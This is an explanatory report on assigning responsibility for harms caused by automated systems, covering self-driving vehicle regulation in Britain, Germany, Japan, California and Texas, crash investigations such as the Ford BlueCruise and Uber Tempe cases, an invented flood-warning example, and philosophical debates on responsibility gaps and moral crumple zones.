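Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) sets out advertising rules that are due to take effect on 7 January 2027. The rules reserve eight terms for approved self-driving vehicles: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". A company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", because "automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle.

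A second offence covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether an unapproved vehicle can drive itself, even if it avoids the eight protected terms. The government will use this offence to deal with "robotaxi" and "AI driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*. Either offence can lead to an unlimited fine and two years in prison. The competition regulator can separately fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

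"Full Self-Driving", the name of a Tesla driver-assistance feature, contains one of the reserved terms. Tesla now calls the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026). The new name makes it much clearer that drivers still have a job to do. But a salesperson who takes both hands off the wheel during a test drive can undo that, so dealers need to train their staff as well as change their brochures.

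### What applies in Britain so far

The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). A week later, the government opened applications for a pilot of taxi-like and bus-like services (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). Uber and the British developer Wayve have begun a supervised taxi service in London (Wilson, *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*, 2026).

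A passenger permit doesn't authorise a vehicle under the self-driving test. The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and that statement was still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September. Without an authorised vehicle, nobody can be a user-in-charge, so the immunity doesn't yet protect anyone, including a driver who reads a newspaper in a car on sale today.

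Much of the detail is also missing. In July, the government had not yet responded to the evidence it had gathered on authorisation, data, enforcement and investigations. A company planning a service should therefore write down who will perform each of the driver's former duties during the pilot, and revise the list when the regulations arrive.

### Germany and Japan put a person in the driver's place

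Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a human who can work remotely. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, the supervisor assesses the manoeuvre it proposes and decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle stops itself safely. The job doesn't require watching the vehicle continuously, so it is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving.

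Germany assigns the supervision of self-driving vehicles to an individual, while Britain gives the equivalent work to a licensed organisation. The German approach makes it easier to find out who made a decision, but one supervisor can't stay in control when hundreds of cars need help at once. German law partly addresses this by making the vehicle's keeper responsible for ensuring the supervisor's tasks are done. An investigator should therefore ask how many vehicles the supervisor had to handle, as well as what the supervisor did.

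Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who may work in the vehicle or remotely. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and the police, and send someone to the scene if nobody from the company is there. The duty to help at the scene is easy to overlook when dividing up the driver's job, and a remote worker can't put out a warning triangle or help an injured cyclist.

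### California

In the United States, federal rules deal mainly with how manufacturers build vehicles, while states decide who counts as the driver. For example, Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the federal road safety regulator sent the White House a proposal to adapt its brake standard to automated vehicles. That could make it easier to sell a car without a brake pedal, but state law would still determine who gets the ticket if the car runs a red light.

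California police had no good way to ticket a car with nobody in it. Under a 2024 law, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours (AGORA, *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, 2024). Police could start issuing these notices on 1 July 2026, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

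Critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line pointed out that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company after a notice. The DMV has since gained the power to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may run, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that the consequences of the citation matter more. He's right about the fine, and a limit on fleet size would cost a robotaxi company far more, but the notices will influence its behaviour only if the DMV is willing to impose such a limit.

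California has more precise rules for emergencies. Since July 2026, companies running driverless cars must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, much faster than Waymo's hotline did during the San Francisco blackout. The person who answers must know where the cars are and be able to stop one, have it moved or let an official move it. Officials can also send a message marking an area that cars must leave or avoid, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The deadline doesn't cover clearing the streets. A car that has lost its connection or is stuck behind others will still be in the area, so fire crews also need to know how to move it by hand.

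California also regulates remote staff, and the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* classifies them by what they do. Someone driving a car remotely, as Tesla's operators were when they crashed in Austin, would be a remote driver, while a worker who tells a car that the traffic lights are out would be a remote assistant.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid for the past three years | Valid now |
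| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving record | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten | No equivalent rule |
| Training | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |
| Power to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same standards to commercial services. These standards settle, at least for licensing, whether remote assistants are driving. But a wrong answer from an assistant can still send a car past a stopped school bus, so assistants shouldn't be tested less rigorously just because their requirements are lighter. The rules also require companies to explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, but don't set a minimum. The DMV should ask for that calculation for a day when the whole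 fleet needs help.

### Texas

A 2025 Texas law makes the automated driving system the vehicle's "operator" while the system is engaged, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Because software can't pay a fine, tickets go to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorised to run it. A handout for police, TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), instead describes the operator as whoever engages the system. The statute takes precedence, although officers at the roadside are more likely to have the handout.

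Companies have needed state authorisation to run commercial driverless services in Texas since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. To get it, a company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails. It must also submit a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. The rules followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports. Unlike California's, the Texas law sets no standards for remote staff and no deadline for answering a fire crew's call.

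The state can suspend or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, but it normally has to give the company time to correct the problem first. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may not meet the injury threshold if the fire turns out to be small. Police can still write a ticket for the obstruction, but the company could receive many tickets and keep its authorisation if none of the incidents met the threshold.

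## Finding out what happened after a harm

Before Texas can decide whether to suspend a robotaxi company after an injury, somebody has to establish whether the car, a remote worker or another driver caused it. The injured person and the engineers who have to prevent a repeat need the same facts. Finding those facts depends largely on what the system recorded before it failed.

### Which records matter and who holds them

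Investigators need six kinds of record, which are usually in different hands.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with their times and any gaps | Whether the system had good data | Sensor owner or integrator; for a car, the manufacturer |
| Model and software version, with settings | Whether anyone can reproduce the output | Developer |
| Output and stated confidence | What the system concluded | Developer, sometimes the deployer |
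| What the screen showed | What the user could have known | Often nobody |
| The person's action and its exact time | Whether the person had time to act | Deployer; for a car, the manufacturer |
| Later updates and repairs | Whether the system under examination is the one that failed | Developer |

Agencies can easily forget to keep a record of what was on the screen. A log may show that the software generated an alert at 2:04 but not that another window covered it. An agency can have the software save a screenshot whenever a person approves or rejects something. Screenshots may contain callers' names and addresses, so the agency should limit who can open them.

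The developer has an advantage in any dispute, because it holds most of the records, knows what they mean and may own the only tool that can read them. When a record is missing, an outsider often can't tell whether the developer never made it, lost it or is withholding it, a problem that arose in the lawsuit Benavides v. Tesla. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a British call for evidence from December 2025, mentions proprietary software and encryption keys as possible obstacles for investigators. Many systems delete old logs automatically, so on the day of a serious harm the deployer should write to every supplier, asking it to stop deleting logs and to save a copy of the software as it was when the harm happened.

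### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reported on two fatal crashes from early 2024. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary vehicles at night, and three people died in total. The cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines the records of both cars in detail.

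| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, braking and steering | 74.7 mph; no attempt to avoid the crash | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone; no attempt to avoid the crash |
| Where the driver looked in the last five seconds | At the road for about one second in total | Toward the windscreen throughout |
| What the car detected ahead | Nothing recorded | The last two seconds, with blurry pictures |
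| Alerts telling the driver to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before the crash | 26 seconds before the crash |
| Whether the speed-limit assistance was on | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The gaze records are the most informative. The San Antonio driver glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each time, between longer looks at the navigation screen. The monitoring system still classified him as attentive because a 0.2-second glance was enough to reset its five-second timer.

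In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring system's log recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen. But a photo from two seconds before the crash shows her holding an object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators then had someone look at a phone in that position in a similar car, and the system recorded him as watching the road. A log can accurately record a system's wrong output, so investigators need an independent record, such as the photo, to check it against.

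The San Antonio car had a module that should have recorded what the car detected, but it saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and the NTSB never found the reason. The Philadelphia car first identified a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but gave the detection a confidence score of zero, and automatic braking required a score of five. Its software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but there is no record of whether the driver received it.

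Investigators needed Ford's help to extract the driver-assistance data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without that help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. US rules set a standard for basic crash data, such as speed and braking, but don't require carmakers to record what a Level 2 system was doing. The NTSB first asked for such data in 2017, and in 2025 the road-safety regulator dropped a plan to consider requiring it. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the European Union have had to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

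Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as its developer intended and still contribute to a death. The NTSB named both drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of the crashes, but for the Philadelphia crash it also listed Ford's design, which let the car travel far above the speed limit in a work zone.

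### Reporting rules and deadlines

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, a month after it happened. Neither delay broke the American reporting rule, because the reporting period starts only when the company finds out about a crash.

| | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
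|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The developer of a high-risk system | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Tied to the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 for listed uses |
| US standing order, Level 2 cars | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes that meet any of five criteria | Five days after learning of the crash | In force |
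| British inspectors | Nobody yet | Ministers may make rules | None yet | Planned |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued the standing order. It covers a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and any of these applies: someone died or went to hospital, the crash involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, and since 16 June 2025 companies have had five days to report any crash it covers. Separate requirements apply to Levels 3 to 5.

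This kind of deadline favours companies that don't look for crashes. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, whereas Ford's transmissions didn't include whether an airbag had deployed, so these figures can't be used to rank the two companies' safety. The figures also contain errors because, according to NHTSA, companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order. The NTSB wants new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically.

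Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A deployer who identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer and then the authorities. The developer must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

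Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specify most of what a log must contain, so a developer could arguably comply without recording what the operator saw on screen. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short if a family takes a year to find a lawyer. A flood-forecasting tool may not count as high-risk, in which case the agency using it gets only the records it is entitled to under its contract.

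### Leaving blame to others

Aviation investigators work under an international standard, Annex 13, that makes preventing accidents their only purpose. They look for causes and recommend changes, while police, courts and insurers deal with fault and payment. The NTSB keeps the same separation when it investigates road crashes. Prosecutors separately charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

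Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, British inspectors will be able to investigate crashes and near misses involving self-driving vehicles. They will be able to demand data, search premises (normally with a warrant) and interview a suspect before the police do. Anyone who obstructs them can go to prison for up to two years. Their reports may include facts from which readers could infer blame, but may not give an opinion on it. The Department for Transport intends their recommendations to be non-binding, and a separate regulator will impose penalties without access to the inspectors' evidence.

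The inspectors have nothing to investigate yet, because their powers cover only authorised self-driving vehicles and Britain has none. Even after Britain authorises some, a crash like the two that the NTSB investigated would remain outside their powers, because a Level 2 car can't be authorised. According to *DfT Road Safety Strategy published*, the government has also promised a broader Road Safety Investigation Branch, which could investigate such crashes if its remit includes driver assistance.

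The main reason to investigate causes separately from blame is that people hide mistakes when admitting them is dangerous. A duty officer who expects to be dismissed won't volunteer that everyone on the night shift ignores a certain alarm, yet that may be the most useful fact in the inquiry. An investigator who doesn't have to find a culprit can also spend more time on design and staffing, and can study a near miss in which nobody has a legal claim.

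Victims have a strong objection to restrictions on sharing investigators' evidence, because they may need it to obtain compensation and the investigators may be the only people outside the company who have seen all of it. US law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. In Britain, an inspector who passes on information without authority will commit a crime, although ministers can make rules that allow disclosure. Non-binding recommendations can also lead to no action, as the NTSB's 2017 request for better crash data did.

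The best compromise is to protect what people tell investigators and release what machines recorded. The threat of a lawsuit may stop an officer from talking, but it can't change existing gauge readings. It could also lead a company to record less in future, so the law should specify what a system must record. A court can address companies' objections about trade secrets by restricting who reads the data, while still giving the victim's experts access.

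### A method for tracing causes

Once investigators have the records, they can work in four steps.

1. **Fix the timeline.** Put every record on one clock and note how certain each time is. The police report on the Philadelphia crash gives 3:20 a.m., while the car's data gives 3:16. An error of that size could decide whether an officer had time to act.
2. **Find each point where a different act would have avoided the harm.** The act has to be specific, such as "phone the river watcher at 2:10". Nobody can test "take more care". Where possible, rerun the same software version with the changed input.
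3. **Ask whether the party could have known, and had time.** Use only what was available at that moment, including what a reasonable check would have revealed.
4. **Separate necessary causes from those that only added risk.** A cause was necessary if the harm would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. Other failings made the harm more likely but probably didn't decide the outcome.

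### The missed flood warning

In an invented case, a county sends no flood warning and a resident of a riverside street drowns. The county's policy is to warn when the chance of flooding reaches 10 percent. Residents need 30 minutes to leave.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks earlier | The developer releases an update that flags missing gauge data; the agency skips it | Release note, agency emails |
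| 1:10 a.m. | Debris breaks the upstream gauge, which last read 2.1 metres | Gauge log |
| 1:15 | The model starts reusing the 2.1-metre reading as if it were new | Developer's server log |
| 2:05 | The river passes the warning level | Estimate from a second gauge |
| 2:24:00 | A resident reports water on the path. The screen shows a 6 percent chance of flooding, "high confidence", and gives the officer 90 seconds to decide | Call recording, saved screen |
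| 2:25:10 | The officer decides against a warning | Agency log |
| 2:35 | The last moment for a useful warning passes | Calculation |
| 3:05 | Water enters the houses | Emergency calls |

The investigators then test one change at a time.

| Change | Would it have avoided the death? | Could the party have known, and had time? |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge keeps working | Probably; with the estimated levels, the model recommends a warning at 2:05 | The operator had inspected it that month and couldn't have predicted the debris |
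| The model shows that data is missing | Probably; the officer would have learned of the gap by 1:20 | Yes; another customer had reported the fault months earlier |
| The agency installs the update | Probably, for the same reason | It had eight weeks, but the release note said only "display improvements" |
| The agency allows ten minutes for the decision | Probably; checking the second gauge takes four | Yes; an exercise would have revealed this |
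| The officer sends a warning anyway | Probably | No; the screen hid the gap, and the check took longer than 90 seconds |
| The officer has no other incidents to handle | Probably not; 90 seconds would still have been too short | The agency knew how few staff it had |

The first five rows all describe necessary causes, so looking for a single "root cause" would leave out most of the case. The officer's decision is one of them, but it fails the third step because the officer followed the 10 percent policy and had no time to discover that the 6 percent figure was wrong. The workload in the last row only added risk, but the agency should still reduce it because it might be a necessary cause on another night.

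The skipped update is the hardest to assess. The agency could have asked what "display improvements" meant, but the developer knew the update fixed a safety fault and didn't say so. If an email shows that the developer's staff phoned to explain, the agency's position becomes much worse.

The test for necessary causes is weak when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the phone alert system was also down that night, and the county had no other way to warn people. Repairing either the gauge or the alert system alone would then have saved nobody, so each party could argue that its own failure made no difference. Investigators should also test failures in combination, and report both if fixing them together would have prevented the death.

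These findings depend on the saved screen and the version log. If the agency had installed the update the morning after the flood and kept neither record, anyone who then tried the system would have seen a clear notice that gauge data was missing and concluded that the officer had ignored it.

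## Judging who is to blame

The saved screen proves that the flood officer didn't ignore a warning, but it doesn't show who is to blame for the resident's death. A person is normally to blame only if they had some control over what happened, knew or should have known the relevant facts, and had a fair chance to act differently. The officer had control, because sending a warning took one click, but didn't meet the other two conditions.

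Automation can weaken an overseer's control, knowledge and fair chance to act differently. Overseers have little control over a system that acts too fast to stop, and they lack knowledge when the screen doesn't show that data is missing. They have no fair chance to act differently when they have 90 seconds for a four-minute check, or when they must concentrate for hours without a lapse.

A person who had no chance to prevent an accident at the last moment may still be to blame for it. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to brake in time but is to blame for having driven at all. Anyone judging an overseer therefore has to look at earlier choices too, including those of the people who designed the overseer's job.

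### The problem of many hands

Each of those other people may have had only part of the control and knowledge. In the flood case, the developer's engineers knew about the fault but didn't know that the county had skipped the update. The manager who allowed 90 seconds for a decision didn't know that the screen could hide missing data.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He points out that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thinks two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. The head of the agency may have had no way to know about the fault, and blaming everyone would mean blaming even the employee who objected to the 90-second limit.

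Thompson would instead judge each person by what they caused and whether they did it willingly. In the flood case, that would mean blaming whoever knowingly described a safety repair as "display improvements". The approach works less well when nobody did anything so clearly wrong. If someone dies after ten people each took a small, defensible shortcut, the blame each deserves may seem far too small.

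### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

With many hands, the blame is hard to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, there may be none to find. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. They must know the facts, be able to decide freely, and have other options.
2. With ordinary machines, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal use and the manufacturer for its defects.
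3. Programmers of learning machines give up much of their control. They can read and correct a list of written rules, but they can't do that with a neural network, which stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers.
4. A machine that goes on learning in use also changes after it leaves the factory. It learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable.
5. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it has more information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
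6. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the work.

Machines will therefore do more and more things that nobody controls well enough to be fairly held responsible for. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

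Steps 3 and 4 don't apply equally to every system. A call-ranking program may stay the same between updates, so its developer can test each version. The developer still can't tell from the program's numbers why it ranked a call as it did, but can measure how often it is wrong.

### Three replies

Philosophers including Johannes Himmelreich, Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs think that the gap is smaller, or less worrying, than it first appears. Much of it closes if one considers that, before the machine acted, people decided to build it, release it and use it for a particular job.

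Matthias anticipates part of this reply, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning. But he holds that knowing a machine's average performance isn't enough to make someone responsible, because an average can't guarantee that any particular lift will work properly. This sets the standard for blame too high. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict which child will step into the road, but is still to blame for taking the risk. By the same reasoning, an agency that knows its system ranks 2 percent of emergencies too low can be to blame for using it without phoning back the callers who wait longest.

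In the remaining cases, everyone took reasonable care. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The same may be true of some deaths involving AI, but a family will find this harder to accept if a company was profiting from the risk. The reply also doesn't settle how much testing is reasonable, and a developer that tests little will produce less evidence against itself.

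Another reply is that several different problems share the name "responsibility gap". Philosophers have since separated four of them:

- Nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm (the culpability gap, which was Matthias's main concern).
- Nobody can explain to the people affected why it happened (the moral accountability gap).
- Officials can't account for it to the public (the public accountability gap).
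- The people who build and use the system don't recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm (the active responsibility gap).

Distinguishing these problems is useful because they need different remedies. Good logs help with explanations, and training may help people recognise their duties. But a county could fully explain the missed flood warning and still have nobody to blame, so the first problem can remain after the other three are solved.

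The third reply is that people can take responsibility in advance. A county board can announce that it will answer for an automatic siren, including its false alarms. If the siren fails, the board then has to explain why and put it right, even if no member could have foreseen the particular failure. But agreeing to answer for a harm doesn't make someone deserve blame for it. If an agency orders a junior officer to sign for a system the officer can't control, it has only chosen whom people will blame.

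### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that officer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system's reputation by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over.

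One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus, the manufacturer, already knew of the icing problem, but nobody had yet replaced the sensors on this aircraft. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can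 be judged to have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault, and because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes news at once and they could see that something was wrong but could do little about it.

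The idea explains where blame tends to fall, but not whether a particular operator deserved it, which depends on how much control the operator really had.

### What happened in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the crash.

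| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has detected nothing | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
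| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel; the car is doing 39 mph |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also couldn't anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

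Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes weren't built to choose between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the carmaker, but an independent British test on a closed track also found that the system would avoid a dummy or slow the car considerably.

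### The operator and the company

Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told NTSB investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no input at that time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on the passenger seat. The place she was looking at was outside the cabin camera's view. If the lawyers were right, she was neglecting the road to read her employer's messages, which would make her conduct less selfish, though Uber banned phone use while driving.

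The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The street lighting was adequate, and nothing blocked the view.

Uber had plenty of warning that operators might not pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked the cabin videos only after somebody reported a problem, so it probably missed other violations. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Its self-driving unit had no safety department, and the head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

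The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Unlike the NTSB, prosecutors had to decide who was to blame. The county attorney's office for the Tempe area had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), took the case only to decide on charges and found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further reasons. The decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, so the public never learned how Polk had weighed the cut in crew or the unwatched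 videos.

Polk sent the question of the operator's conduct back for further investigation. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Was the operator a scapegoat?

The case for blaming Vasquez is simple. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. She knew the rule about phones, had completed three weeks of training, and had working brakes and a clear view. Britain's immunity for a user-in-charge wouldn't protect someone in this job, because it applies only to cars that don't need watching. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reports that police called the crash "entirely avoidable".

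Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB's conclusion doesn't fit its own analysis. The investigators explained that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had already driven the route dozens of times without a crash. Yet they named her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. Her lawyer made a similar point in court, saying that with only one person in the car, somebody was bound to be hurt eventually. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that road safety advocates also objected to charging only the person behind the wheel.

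Vasquez's treatment looks even harsher because luck played a part. Nine other operators who broke the phone rule got extra training. Vasquez may have done nothing worse than they did, but someone was crossing the road when she looked down.

The scapegoat argument is weak because it treats two kinds of inattention alike. Nobody deserves punishment for a mind that wanders after an hour on an empty road, which is a human limitation. Playing a television show while supervising a test car is a choice. Boredom makes that choice predictable, which is a reason to blame the employer for not guarding against it, but it doesn't make the choice unavoidable. Vasquez also had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because their instruments misled them, while she could have learned what she needed to know by looking up.

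Vasquez was therefore rightly blamed for not watching the road, and the crumple zone describes how others escaped their share of the blame. Uber's managers had more time to think than she did, and they had records of the kind of behaviour that preceded the crash. Blaming her doesn't reduce the blame they deserve. Matthias's responsibility gap hardly arises here, because the discarded positions, the one-second pause and the disabled brakes were design choices that people could have changed. Uber did change them before it resumed testing that December.

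It is harder to say which managers to blame, or whether anyone at Uber committed a crime. Thompson's approach would require finding out who approved the cut to one operator, what they knew about the phone violations, and whether anyone objected. The NTSB's report doesn't name those people, and no criminal trial examined their actions.

### Questions before disciplining or prosecuting an overseer

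Someone deciding whether to punish an overseer can ask:

1. What exactly did the person do, and which instruction or duty did it break?
2. What could the person see and know at that moment?
3. Did the person have the power and the time to do something else?
4. Would a trained colleague in the same position probably have done the same?
5. Was it a slip, a reasonable judgment that turned out wrong, or a risk that the person knowingly took?
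6. Did the organisation know about this behaviour, tolerate it or reward it?
7. Who else made a choice that the harm depended on, and is anyone examining that choice?
8. Would the answer be the same if nobody had been hurt?

A slip usually calls for a change to the system, and people usually should not be penalized for a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. Discipline is appropriate when someone ignored a duty they could have met. Prosecution should be rarer still, and should at least require that the person knowingly put others at serious risk. Legal tests differ, however, and some countries punish carelessness alone.

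Suppose two dispatchers work through the same storm. The first accepts a ranking that puts an elderly man near the bottom of the queue with "minor fall". His daughter had said he couldn't lift one arm, but the system's transcript left that out. He has had a stroke, and dies before an ambulance comes. The second overrides a ranking that puts a woman with breathing trouble first. After hearing a mother scream, the dispatcher sends the only free ambulance to her unconscious child instead. The child has fainted and soon recovers, but the woman dies.

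| | Followed a wrong ranking | Overrode a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| What the dispatcher knew | "Minor fall", with nothing about the arm | That both callers might be in danger |
| Power and time | Could change the ranking, but had no time to replay the call | Could change the ranking at once |
| What a colleague would do | Probably the same | Many would choose the child |
| Kind of act | Reasonable reliance | Reasonable judgment |
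| Others to examine | Whoever tested the transcription and set the workload | Whoever decided how many ambulances to have ready |

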